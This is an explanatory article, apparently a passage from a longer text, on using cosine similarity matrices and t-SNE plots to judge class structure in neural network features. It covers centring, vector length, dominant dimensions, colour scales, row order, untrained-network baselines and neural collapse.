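# Measuring class structure in neural network features with similarity matrices and t-SNE plots

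## What the two pictures are and what is claimed from them

A neural network that classifies images computes several long lists of numbers, called features, from each image before it produces an answer. Researchers often want to know whether these features are organised by class, so that two photographs of cats have similar features while a cat and a truck have different ones. They usually check by drawing one of two pictures. One is a similarity matrix, a square grid with a row and a column for every image, where each cell's shade shows how similar two images' features are. If the rows and columns are sorted by class and the features are organised by class, bright squares appear along the diagonal. The other is a scatterplot made with t-SNE, a method that tends to place images with similar features close together. Researchers colour the dots by class and look for separate clusters.

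Researchers have used these pictures to support claims ranging from a remark about one set of numbers to the assertion that a network understands what is in its images. The pictures are much better evidence for some of these claims than for others.

### Layers, feature vectors and labels

A neural network computes in layers. Rauber, Fadel and colleagues give the standard description in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*. Each artificial neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Layers between the input and the final answer are called hidden layers. The list of one layer's activations for one input is a feature vector, which serves as a new description of that input. One of the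 networks that Rauber and colleagues built takes a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels (784 numbers) and has four hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each. Every digit therefore has four feature vectors of 1,000 numbers, one for each hidden layer, and a figure is hard to interpret unless its layer is identified.

A label is the class that a dataset assigns to an input, such as "digit 3". Training adjusts the network's weights in many small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are on a set of labelled examples. Held-out data are inputs not used in training. They are kept separate because a network can overfit, which means it fits peculiarities of its training examples that do not recur in other data.

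Class structure is the degree to which feature vectors of inputs with the same label resemble each other more than those of inputs with different labels. To measure resemblance one can take the inner product of two vectors: multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. The table of inner products between all pairs of feature vectors is the Gram matrix. Long vectors produce large inner products even when they point in rather different directions, so researchers often scale every vector to length one first. The inner product then equals the cosine of the angle between the two vectors,

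$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The Gram matrix of the scaled vectors is the cosine similarity matrix.

### Four points worked by hand

Suppose a layer has only two neurons and the data hold four inputs. Class A has the feature vectors A1 = (1, 0) and A2 = (0.96, 0.28). Class B has B1 = (0, 1) and B2 = (0.28, 0.96). All four already have length one, since 0.96² + 0.28² = 0.9216 + 0.0784 = 1, so each inner product is a cosine. Between A1 and A2 it is 1 × 0.96 + 0 × 0.28 = 0.96. Between A2 and B2 it is 0.96 × 0.28 + 0.28 × 0.96, or about 0.54. The whole matrix, with the inputs in class order, looks like this:

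| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.28 |
| A2 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| B1 | 0 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.96 |
| B2 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 1 |

The within-class similarity is 0.96 in both classes. The between-class similarities are 0, 0.28, 0.28 and 0.54, with an average of about 0.27. Shading high values brightly produces the block pattern, with one bright square at the top left and another at the bottom right. The pattern can be more or less clear. A2 and B2 lean towards each other, so their similarity of 0.54 would appear as a grey cell in a region that should be dark.

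Now list the same inputs in the order A1, B1, A2, B2:

| | A1 | B1 | A2 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| B1 | 0 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| A2 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.54 |
| B2 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 1 |

The squares are gone, although the similarities are unchanged. A reader can still find the two values of 0.96 when there are only four inputs, but a matrix of 2,000 inputs in arbitrary order looks like noise no matter how well the features group.

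However, whether sorting produces blocks depends on both the features and the labels. Sorting by wrong labels that put A1 and B1 in one class and A2 and B2 in another would also give the second table. Under those labels, the average within-class similarity is about 0.27 and the average between-class similarity is 0.62, whereas class structure requires the within-class average to be higher.

The four points can be plotted directly, because the two numbers for each input give its position on the page. A layer of 1,000 neurons gives 1,000 numbers per input, so plotting it requires dimensionality reduction. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) defines this as constructing representatives that have far fewer numbers than the original samples, while aiming to preserve certain characteristics of the data. Those characteristics depend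 on the method. Of the eleven methods the paper tabulates, principal component analysis keeps the error of reconstructing the original data small, metric multidimensional scaling preserves distances, and t-SNE preserves neighbours.

In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) note that eleven points can all be equally far from one another in ten dimensions, and that a two-dimensional map cannot reproduce this. In two dimensions, at most three points can be equally far apart. If a network kept ten classes at exactly equal distances, every two-dimensional plot would have to put some classes closer together than others.

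The labels determine only the order of the rows in the matrix and the colours of the dots in the plot. The similarities and positions come from the feature vectors alone, so, as van der Maaten and Hinton write, the colours provide a way to evaluate how well a map preserves similarities within each class. This is an advantage, though training may already have used the same labels to shape the features.

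### Where the pictures came from

*The History of the Cluster Heat Map* (Wilkinson and Friendly, 2009) traces shaded matrices to publications of the late 19th century. A cluster heat map is a grid of shaded tiles whose rows and columns are ordered so that similar ones are adjacent, with trees in the margins to show how the clusters nest. The data determine this order, whereas the labels determine the order in a class-sorted matrix, and the two kinds of picture are easy to confuse in print. An algorithm that places similar rows side by side will tend to gather bright cells near the diagonal whatever the labels are, so a caption should state how the author chose the order.

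Neuroscientists use a matrix similar to the class-sorted one. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes a square table with the same stimuli, in the same order, along both sides. Each entry measures how much the brain activity patterns for two stimuli differ. The diagonal is zero because it compares each stimulus with itself, and class structure would appear as blocks of low values. *THINGSvision*, a software package from 2021, computes such tables from neural network activations, with cosine distance as an option.

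Some researchers in representation learning, the study of how networks form useful features, have made the arrangement behind the block pattern a goal of training. *ReduNet* (2021) states that features of the same class should be "highly correlated and coherent" and features of different classes as incoherent as possible. It also requires a common scaling, such as length one for every vector, so that different representations can be compared. *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations* (2020) proves that, when the feature space has enough dimensions for all the classes, the best solution under this objective makes the features of different classes orthogonal. Their inner products are then zero, so a sorted matrix would be blank outside its blocks. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) restates this aim. Ordinary classifiers can develop a related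 arrangement late in training without any such objective, a phenomenon known as neural collapse.

*Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020) uses "class block structure" to mean only that one can index a collection of vectors by class and by example within the class. Raw training images have this structure by definition, so the phrase does not imply that a similarity matrix would show bright squares.

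The scatterplot has a shorter history. Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-SNE as a general tool for looking at data with many dimensions. One of their main demonstrations used 6,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. They compressed each image's pixel values to 30 numbers with principal component analysis and ran t-SNE on those, without using a neural network. The digit classes separated almost perfectly.

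Others soon applied the method to hidden layers. In speech recognition, Mohamed, Hinton and Penn (2012), in *Understanding How Deep Belief Networks Perform Acoustic Modelling*, used a reduced-dimension picture of feature vectors to help explain why their networks did well. Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013), in *DeCAF*, made similar pictures for a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They coloured the dots by broader groupings, such as indoor and outdoor, rather than by those categories. Features near the output of a classifier ought to be separable by class anyway, they reasoned, so a plot coloured by class would be "not very interesting". They found clear clusters in a late hidden layer and none in the first pooling layer, an early stage of the network.

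### Five claims

Authors attach at least five different claims to pictures of this kind:

1. These features group by label.
2. Training produced the grouping.
3. The grouping holds for new inputs.
4. The network uses the grouping to decide.
5. The network understands the classes.

The claims are ordered by how much a reader has to accept, but a later claim need not imply an earlier one. For example, claim 3 can hold where claim 2 fails if the raw images already group by class.

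Claim 1 is only about the vectors in the figure. The four-point example satisfies it, and so does a good t-SNE plot of a trained layer, to the extent that the plot is faithful to the original vectors.

Claim 2 requires a comparison, because a plot of the trained network alone doesn't show how much of the class structure was there before training. Rauber and colleagues scored each t-SNE plot by taking every point's six nearest neighbours in the plot and averaging the share that had the same class as the point. For 2,000 MNIST test images, the average was 89.12% for raw pixels, 83.78% for the last hidden layer of an untrained network with random weights, and 98.36% for that layer after training. The untrained score surprised them because they had expected the classes to be much more mixed. Most of the agreement on MNIST was therefore present before training. On SVHN, a harder collection of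 photographed house numbers, the untrained network reached only 20.94% and the trained one 67%, so training accounts for far more of the agreement there.

A t-SNE plot offers no guarantee about points outside it, including inputs the network has never processed. Van der Maaten and Hinton remark that visualisation aims to show the structure in the data at hand, not to generalise, so they see little harm in running the method several times and keeping the best map. Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, add that extra points would change the positions of all the others. Evidence for claim 3 therefore has to come from passing held-out inputs through the network and drawing the picture from their features, as Hoyt and Owen did for images of clothing. The difference between training and held-out images can be modest. On SVHN,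 Rauber and colleagues measured 71.43% for training images and 67% for test images in the same layer.

Claim 4 is about cause. Positions in a plot often match the network's answers. For example, Rauber and colleagues found a handwritten 3 beside the cluster of 5s, and the network had classified it as a 5. This is suggestive but still a correlation. A direct test would alter the features and check whether the answer changes. Hoyt and Owen give a reason for caution. In the earlier layers of their clothing network, images of bags formed two well-separated clusters, roughly those with a raised handle and those without. By the last layers the two had apparently merged. Both kinds have the label "bag", and the training objective doesn't reward telling them apart. A grouping can therefore be clear in one layer and largely discarded by later ones.

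Claim 5 is the hardest to assess, partly because "understands" has no agreed test. At a minimum, it seems to require that the features track what makes something a member of the class. A network might instead tell cows from camels by the grass or sand behind them. The background is then a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the data at hand without defining the class. The first four claims would all be true of this network: its features would group by label, training could well have produced the grouping, the grouping would hold for new photographs with the usual backgrounds, and the network would use it to decide. Both pictures would look the same as they would for a network that recognized the animals themselves.

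Papers often show evidence for claim 1 but state one of the later claims. Donahue and colleagues present their plots as insight into the "semantic capacity" of their features. Their evidence is somewhat better than claim 1 requires, since they plotted held-out images "to avoid overfitting effects" and included two older, hand-designed kinds of image feature that failed to separate the same groups. But they did not include an untrained copy of the network in the comparison, and "semantic" there means only agreement with categories in a hierarchy of word meanings. Classifiers trained on the features reached 86.9% accuracy on Caltech-101, a different set of object photographs, and this result, rather than the plots, supports their claim that the features are useful for new tasks. Rauber and colleagues count five earlier papers, including *DeCAF* and the speech study, that used such plots as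 high-level evidence that a model works well.

De Bodt and colleagues note that such plots are often misused, and regard them as a source of hypotheses that need separate confirmation. The house-number study tested one such hypothesis. In the plots of SVHN features, each digit class had split into two clusters, one with dark digits on light backgrounds and the other with light digits on dark. Rauber and colleagues guessed that this distinction was hindering the networks, so they converted the images to outlines, which removes it, and trained again. Test accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points for the simpler of their two networks and by 0.65 for the other, and the double clusters disappeared.

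## Computing the similarity matrix

The computation itself is short. Put the feature vectors of *n* inputs into the rows of a table *Z*, scale every row to length one, and multiply *Z* by its own transpose:

$$G = ZZ^\top, \qquad G_{ij} = z_i \cdot z_j .$$

In *Efficient Maximal Coding Rate Reduction by Variational Forms*, Baek, Wu and colleagues (2022) computed a cosine similarity matrix from the unit-length features of training images. They sorted the features by class, took every inner product and plotted the absolute values as a heat map. Several of these choices can vary, and each can create or hide a block pattern.

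### Layer, pooling and sample

The choice of layer should depend on the claim. The last hidden layer suits a claim about the information that reaches the final decision. A claim about how class structure builds up with depth needs several layers, plotted with the same settings. The layer is best chosen in advance, because a search through twenty layers will usually turn up one that looks good.

Many layers produce several lists of activations per input. A convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters all over an image, produces one for every position. A language model produces one for every token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Pooling combines these lists into a single feature vector, usually by averaging them. Joining them end to end also gives a single vector, but then two photographs with the same cat at opposite edges of the frame can have low similarity, because the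 inner product only compares activations at the same position.

Averaging token features can make longer texts look more similar to one another. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words and averaged token features from DeBERTa-v3, a language model not trained to compare sentences. The mean cosine between comments rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150, although the comments were the same. A class with longer texts can therefore have a brighter square in a sorted matrix, whatever the texts are about. The size of the effect depends on the network. The mean cosine rose from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE, which was trained for sentence similarity, but stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with mpnet, another such network. Liu and Shu recommend comparing texts within bands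 of similar length. For a class-sorted matrix, one can draw the sample so that every class has the same mix of lengths.

Each class should also contribute the same number of inputs. The area of a class's square grows with the square of its share of the inputs, so a class with 60% of the inputs fills 36% of the picture and a class with 2% fills 0.04%. If there are too many classes to show, drawing some at random is safer than selecting them by hand, because the area outside the squares will probably be darker for ten unrelated categories than for ten breeds of dog. Baek and colleagues drew ten classes at random from datasets with 100 and 200 classes.

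Very large samples can make the classes in a figure look more uniform than they are. If a matrix with 5,000 rows is printed 500 pixels wide, each pixel covers 100 cells, and software that averages those cells smooths away much of the variation between individual inputs.

### Vector length and the shared mean

Unequal vector lengths can produce a block pattern in raw inner products even when the vectors' directions have no class structure. Suppose any two inputs have a cosine of 0.5 whatever their labels, but class A's vectors have length 3 and class B's have length 1. The inner products are then 4.5 within A, 1.5 between the classes and 0.5 within B. The plot shows a bright square for class A at the top left, which disappears when the vectors are scaled to length one.

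*ReduNet* also allows a milder normalization that scales each class as a whole so that the squared lengths of its features add up to the number of features in the class. This prevents one class from dominating another while keeping the differences in length within each class.

Rescaling a network's neurons can change the cosines without changing the network's outputs. In a network whose neurons replace negative values with zero (the ReLU function), for example, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) makes a related point about learned embeddings, whose inner products can be uniquely determined while their cosines are arbitrary. A cosine of 0.7 therefore has no fixed meaning across networks, and only comparisons within a matrix are informative.

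The most common problem is a large component that all feature vectors share. *The False Resonance* (2026) sampled 1,000 random pairs of speech recordings from each of six datasets and found cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.98 for their features in emotion2vec, a network for emotional speech. Researchers call this anisotropy, meaning that the vectors lie in a narrow cone. Image classifiers have a shared component too. Papyan measured how far features extend along each main direction and traced the largest value to the global mean.

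Centring removes this component. It subtracts the average feature vector *μ* before scaling:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{(x_i-\mu)\cdot(x_j-\mu)}{\|x_i-\mu\|\,\|x_j-\mu\|}.$$

The order of centring and scaling matters. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) took inner products between one fixed vector and the vectors that a language model uses to score possible next tokens. Scaling alone left these inner products nearly uncorrelated with their original values, whereas centring before scaling kept the correlation strong. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) centres by default. If the classes are unequal in size, the average of the class means is a better centre *μ* than the average of all inputs, which is closer to the largest class.

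In the four-point example, the mean is (0.56, 0.56). Centring leaves the within-class cosine at 0.96 and moves the between-class average from 0.27 to −0.98. The grey cell for A2 and B2 goes from 0.54 to −0.94, which makes the two classes easier to distinguish in the plot.

Some of that cleanness is arithmetic. Centred vectors add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero as well:

$$\sum_i \|\tilde x_i\|^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} \tilde x_i \cdot \tilde x_j = 0 .$$

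Here $\tilde x_i$ is $x_i - \mu$. The first sum is positive, so the second must be negative, and high values inside the squares force low ones outside. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, applies this to *K* class means. If the means have equal lengths after centring, their average pairwise cosine is exactly −1/(*K* − 1), or −0.11 for ten classes, however they are arranged. An average close to that number is therefore not evidence that training spaced the classes out, but the spread of the individual cosines around it is informative.

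The same caution applies to a result in *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026). The paper grouped the activations of two networks with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups, and compared the group centres. Centring lowered the mean cosine from 0.298 to −0.001 in the image network DINOv2 and from 0.362 to 0.002 in the language model Pythia-160m. This confirms that a shared mean had inflated the raw cosines. The near-zero averages are weak evidence that the centres spread evenly around the origin, because centring forces the average close to zero when there are many centres of similar length.

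Centring can also hide a real group. Liu and Shu re-analysed 293 short stories from an experiment in which some writers had received an idea from an AI system. In the raw features, these writers' stories were more alike than stories written without help, under all three networks tried. After centring and rescaling, they were less alike under all three. The AI-assisted stories lay close to the overall mean, so subtracting it left short vectors, and rescaling these to full length also amplified their noise. Any class near the average of the others can lose its square in the matrix in the same way, however tight the class is. Both versions are therefore worth computing. If they disagree, squared distances between the unscaled features offer a third measure, since centring doesn't change them.

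### Dominant dimensions

A few neurons sometimes account for nearly all of the similarity. The cosine is a sum with one term per neuron, or dimension. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) averaged each term over random pairs of words to measure how much each dimension contributed. In two late layers of the language model XLNet, one dimension out of 768 supplied about 99% of the mean cosine. In the final layer, that dimension had an average activation of 180, compared with −0.08 for the others. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) also reports oversized dimensions in the speech network wav2vec2.

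If the oversized activation is nearly constant, it adds about the same amount to every cosine, and centring removes it. If it varies a lot between inputs, that one neuron still determines which pairs look similar after centring. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by deleting the top dimension and recomputing the cosines. In the eleventh layer of BERT, another language model, the new values explained under 5% of the variation in the old ones. A block pattern in such a layer may therefore reflect only one neuron, and that neuron need not be important, since the dimensions that dominated the cosine did not dominate the models' predictions.

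Their remedy is to standardise each dimension by centring it and dividing it by its standard deviation. Cosines then agreed better with human judgements of word similarity. Brzozowski and Chung object that the coordinates of a language model's main internal channel are arbitrary, so rescaling them one by one gives special weight to axes that have no special meaning. They think centring alone is sufficient. Their objection seems weaker for a ReLU layer, where the neurons are natural axes because the function acts on each one separately. Standardising has a drawback there too, since it magnifies neurons that barely respond to anything. It is reasonable to compute the largest dimension's share after centring and, if it is large, to show the standardised matrix as well. Another option is to replace the cosine. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) found that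 measures based on ranks or absolute differences did better on networks with crowded features.

### Signed or absolute values

Baek and colleagues plotted absolute similarities because their training objective pushes different classes towards right angles, so only each similarity's distance from zero matters. Taking absolute values also makes vectors that point in opposite directions look identical, which is misleading unless a class is supposed to fill a line or a plane through the origin.

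Taking absolute values makes no difference for uncentred ReLU features, because they have no negative entries and so their cosines are never negative. After centring, it can hide the blocks. In the four-point example, every centred cosine between two different inputs has an absolute value between 0.94 and 1, so the whole matrix looks bright.

### The brightness of an untrained network

Random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost perpendicular. In 512 dimensions, the cosines between them have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) uses random vectors as its baseline and finds that the average cosines in transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are far higher. An untrained network can produce a mean cosine of 0.6, so a value that high doesn't by itself show that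 a network has learned something.

Cho and Saul (2009), in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, worked out what a layer of random weights does to the angle between two inputs. They assumed infinitely many neurons, weights drawn from a normal distribution and no added constants (biases). For ReLU neurons and inputs at an angle θ, the inner product of the outputs is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\,\|x\|\,\|y\|\,\big(\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big).$$

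At θ = 0 this equals the squared length of the input, so dividing by the two lengths gives the new cosine. Inputs with cosine *r* leave the layer with cosine

$$f(r) = \frac{\sqrt{1-r^2} + r\,(\pi - \arccos r)}{\pi}.$$

For perpendicular inputs *r* is 0, and the formula gives 1/π, or 0.32. Feeding each result back in gives the values for deeper layers:

| Cosine of the inputs | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 3 layers |
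|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The cosines rise because ReLU outputs are never negative, so all the feature vectors lie in the same orthant and share a nonzero mean. After three layers, the feature vectors of two unrelated inputs have a cosine more than 13 standard deviations above the average for random directions in 512 dimensions.

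The lower two rows of the table show how random layers affect class blocks. If raw images have a within-class cosine of 0.8 and a between-class cosine of 0.4, the random layers keep the block pattern but shrink the gap from 0.40 to 0.16. A bright matrix with visible blocks is therefore not evidence that training had any effect.

Real layers have finitely many neurons, so their values scatter around the formula's curve. *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* (2017) plots the curve alongside samples from a network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons. Biases and other kinds of layer also change the values, so the formula can't replace measuring an untrained copy of the network. Centring removes the uniform part of the brightness. For example, if 1,000 feature vectors all have a cosine of 0.60 with one another, centring changes each of those cosines to −0.001.

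### Row order

Ordering the rows by a clustering of the same matrix, as in a cluster heat map, can produce blocks even when the data has no groups. For example, random directions spread evenly around a circle have no groups, but if the circle is cut into quarters, the average cosine is 0.81 within a quarter and −0.27 between different quarters. A matrix ordered by quarter therefore has four bright squares.

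The effect is weaker in high dimensions but does not vanish. Each of 1,000 random directions in 512 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.14 with its nearest neighbour. Ordering the matrix so that nearest neighbours sit side by side produces small bright patches along the diagonal, and a colour scale that stops at 0.15 would make them vivid.

Abrahao found the same problem with real features. Categories he formed by running k-means on language model features separated hundreds of times better than shuffled categories. But random point clouds with the same overall spread and no linguistic structure reproduced the separation to within a factor of 1.1 to 1.75. He considers this comparison strict because the clouds retain the directions in which the real categories differ, but most of the apparent effect came from the procedure.

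A clustered order can still be useful for exploration. *Visualizing Classification Structure of Large-Scale Classifiers* (Alsallakh, Yan and colleagues, 2020) plots the similarities between 365 scene categories, computed from a classifier's scores rather than from hidden features. Clustering the rows brought out two large squares, for indoor and outdoor scenes. Ordering them by the dataset's own taxonomy gave smaller, denser squares for its subdivisions. But a clustered order can also scatter a real group. In a matrix of 2,622 celebrities, the algorithm first divided the classes by gender, which scattered the people who usually wear glasses even though their classes were highly similar to one another.

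If the similarity matrix is meant to support a claim about labels, its rows and columns should be grouped by label. The order of the classes also affects the picture, because related classes placed side by side can merge into one larger square. Using an order fixed beforehand, such as the dataset's own, avoids tuning the order to the picture. The examples within each class should be in random order.

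### Colour scale

The end points of the colour scale determine how much contrast a similarity matrix shows. In the untrained network, similarity is 0.87 within classes and 0.71 between them. On a scale from 0 to 1, these cells have 87% and 71% of full brightness, and the squares are faint. On a scale from 0.7 to 0.9, they have about 85% and 5%, and the same matrix shows a clear block pattern. Plotting software often stretches the scale from the smallest to the largest value by default, so an author can exaggerate the contrast without meaning to.

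Including the diagonal in the color scale can hide differences between the other values. The diagonal of a cosine matrix is always 1, so if all other values lie below 0.1, they look uniformly dark. Leaving the diagonal blank avoids this. Skewed values can cause a similar problem. When Alsallakh and colleagues used probabilities, a few very high similarities could mask the broad groups, so they recommend raw scores or ranks instead.

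A colour scale from −1 to 1 with a neutral colour at zero is a good default for signed cosines. If the contrast is too small to see on this scale, adding a second panel with a narrower, labelled scale is better than changing the scale without saying so. Panels meant for comparison need the same inputs, row order and scale. *Graph Cut-guided Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Learning Image Embedding and Clustering* (2024) shows label-sorted matrices of its starting features beside those of its trained features and describes the blocks in the trained features as clearer. That judgement depends on the scale because it is about contrast.

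### All pairs or class averages

With hundreds of classes, a matrix of all pairs of examples is unreadable, so authors draw one cell per pair of classes. There are two ways to fill the cells, and they can give very different pictures.

The first is to average the cosines of individual pairs. For a class of *n* vectors of length one with sum *s*, Liu and Shu give the within-class average as

$$\frac{\|s\|^2 - n}{n(n-1)}.$$

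Subtracting *n* removes each vector's cosine with itself. This matters in small classes. For ten inputs with an average cosine of 0.10, including the self-pairs would raise the average to 0.19. The average cosine between two classes is the inner product of their vector sums divided by the product of their sizes. Neither calculation requires the full matrix, so Liu and Shu could apply the measure to all 6,056,593 comments in their collection.

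The second way is to average each class's vectors and take the cosine between the class means. This discards the variation within classes. If two inputs of the same class have an average cosine of only 0.05 and two inputs of different classes have an average of 0, then with many inputs per class, the class means are perpendicular. The matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which makes the classes look perfectly separated even though the features of two cat images are barely more similar than those of a cat and a truck.

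Even the first way of averaging hides subgroups. The bags with raised and lowered handles in Hoyt and Owen's clothing network would give a single intermediate value, but a matrix of all pairs would show a speckled square. If there are too many classes for one figure, a grid of averages can show all of them, and an all-pairs matrix for ten random classes can show the subgroups within those ten.

### What the caption must state

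A caption should include enough detail for someone else to recompute the figure. Liu and Shu also ask authors to report the mean cosine of random pairs, so that readers can see how much of the brightness is background. The entries on the right describe an imaginary image classifier.

| Setting | Example |
|---|---|
| Layer | Last hidden layer, 512 neurons, after ReLU |
| Pooling | Average over image positions |
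| Inputs | 1,000 held-out images, 100 at random from each of 10 classes |
| Similarity | Cosine, signed |
| Centring | Average of the class means, removed before scaling to length one |
| Rescaling of dimensions | None; largest dimension supplies 2% of the mean within-class cosine |
| Row order | By label, classes in dataset order, random within each class |
| Colour scale | −1 to 1 in all panels, diagonal blank |
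| Cells | Individual pairs, one pixel per cell |
| Mean cosine of random pairs before centring | 0.58 |

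## Which block patterns to expect from a trained network

The block pattern of a trained network depends on its training objective, how long it was trained and how the classes relate to one another. An ordinary classifier tends towards uniformly bright squares on an even background. A network trained to keep its classes at right angles has patchier squares. Related classes can share a larger, fainter square around their individual squares. Real matrices usually fall between these patterns.

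### Neural collapse

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training image classifiers after the classifiers had stopped making errors on their training images. During this stage, which they call the terminal phase of training, the features of the last hidden layer moved towards a simple arrangement they named neural collapse.

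The definition refers to the final layer of a classifier, which holds one weight vector per class. A class's score is the inner product of its weight vector with the feature vector, plus a constant, and the network answers with the highest-scoring class. Neural collapse has four properties:

1. The feature vectors of each class shrink to their class mean.
2. After centring, the class means have equal lengths and every pair of them forms the same angle, the widest that all pairs can share.
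3. Each class's weight vector points in the same direction as its centred class mean.
4. The network picks the class whose mean is nearest to the feature vector.

Neural collapse is unrelated to model collapse, the decline of generative models trained on their own output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also distinguishes the two.

The experiments covered seven image datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, and three network designs. Every class had the same number of training images, and the experiments used no data augmentation (random cropping or flipping). Most networks trained for 350 passes through the data. As training went on, the lengths of the class means became more equal, and so did the cosines between them. Equal cosines are the important evidence because centring alone forces their average close to the predicted value.

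The ideal centred matrix has 1 inside the squares and −1/(*K* − 1) outside them, where *K* is the number of classes. The value outside is −1 for two classes, −0.11 for ten and −0.01 for a hundred. Equally spaced class means need at least *K* − 1 dimensions, so a layer of 512 neurons cannot hold a thousand of them.

Class means at right angles to one another give the same matrix once centred. Suppose the *K* means have length one and every pair has cosine *r*. Subtracting their average leaves each mean with a squared length of (1 − *r*)(*K* − 1)/*K* and each pair with an inner product of −(1 − *r*)/*K*. Dividing the second by the first gives −1/(*K* − 1), whatever *r* was. A centred matrix therefore cannot show whether the classes were originally at right angles (*r* = 0) or crowded into a narrow cone (for example, *r* = 0.6), but the uncentred matrix can. After a ReLU, uncentred cosines are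 never negative, so the background can reach −0.11 (the value for *K* = 10) only after centring. A fully collapsed network may therefore seem to miss the prediction if the matrix is uncentred.

Collapse is a matter of degree. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) stresses that its signs appear before the terminal phase and strengthen gradually during it. A simple approximation relates the degree of collapse to the brightness of the matrix. Let *B* be the squared length of the centred class means and *W* the average squared distance of a feature vector from its class mean. If the feature vectors have similar lengths, the within-class cosine averages about *B*/(*B* + *W*), and the between-class cosine is −1/(*K* − 1) times that. For ten equally spaced classes:

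| *W* as a multiple of *B* | Within-class cosine | Between-class cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | −0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.11 |

A within-class average of 0.5 is thus a long way from collapse, even though the squares would be easy to see.

### Why training past zero error favours collapse

Training can continue to lower a classifier's loss after the classifier stops making errors. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If the correct class's score is higher than each of nine others by *m*, the loss is ln(1 + 9e<sup>−*m*</sup>). This is 1.46 for *m* = 1, 0.06 for *m* = 5 and 0.0004 for *m* = 10. The answer is correct in all three cases, but training continues to increase *m*.

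Training can lower the loss by making the feature vectors longer or by arranging them better. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, discourages long vectors. To see how this affects the arrangement, suppose that training could move each feature vector freely, with a penalty on its squared length. For fixed classifier weights, the loss is a convex function of the features, so replacing all the feature vectors of a class with their mean cannot raise the average loss over that class. The replacement also reduces the average squared length by exactly the within-class variance. Any spread within a class therefore increases the penalty without lowering the loss, so the best solution has none.

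The spacing follows from a similar argument. The squared length of a sum can't be negative, so the average cosine between *K* vectors of length one is at least −1/(*K* − 1). The closest pair has a cosine at least as large as the average, so the same limit applies to it, and only equal spacing reaches that limit. When the leads are large, the smallest leads account for most of the loss, so reducing the loss favors equal spacing.

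Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, cite ten papers that prove collapse in versions of this simplified model. They object that the model leaves out the images. When the features can take any values, only the labels can determine where they end up. Also, real weight decay acts on the network's weights and affects its features only indirectly. Papyan and colleagues used weight decay in every experiment, so their results don't isolate its effect.

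The four properties are provably closely linked. If the features have collapsed to equally spaced means, the best final layer has weight vectors parallel to the means and assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean. This holds for the squared-error solution and for the solution that gradient descent approaches under cross-entropy. A matrix that shows the first two properties is therefore indirect evidence for the other two, if the final layer is close to optimal.

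A clear block pattern is limited evidence that the network is good. Papyan and colleagues found that test accuracy rose during the terminal phase in 18 of 21 combinations of dataset and network, but the median gain was only 0.35 percentage points. On ImageNet, accuracy fell for two of the three networks, in one case from 65.04% to 62.38%. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports settings in which more collapse on the training data was associated with worse test performance, and an example in which the test features did not collapse at all.

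### Blocks in the tangent kernel

Some papers on neural collapse show a class-sorted matrix that looks like a feature similarity matrix but measures something else. The neural tangent kernel compares two inputs by how the network's output for each of them responds to small changes in the weights. For an output *f*,

$$\Theta(x_i, x_j) = \nabla_w f(x_i) \cdot \nabla_w f(x_j),$$

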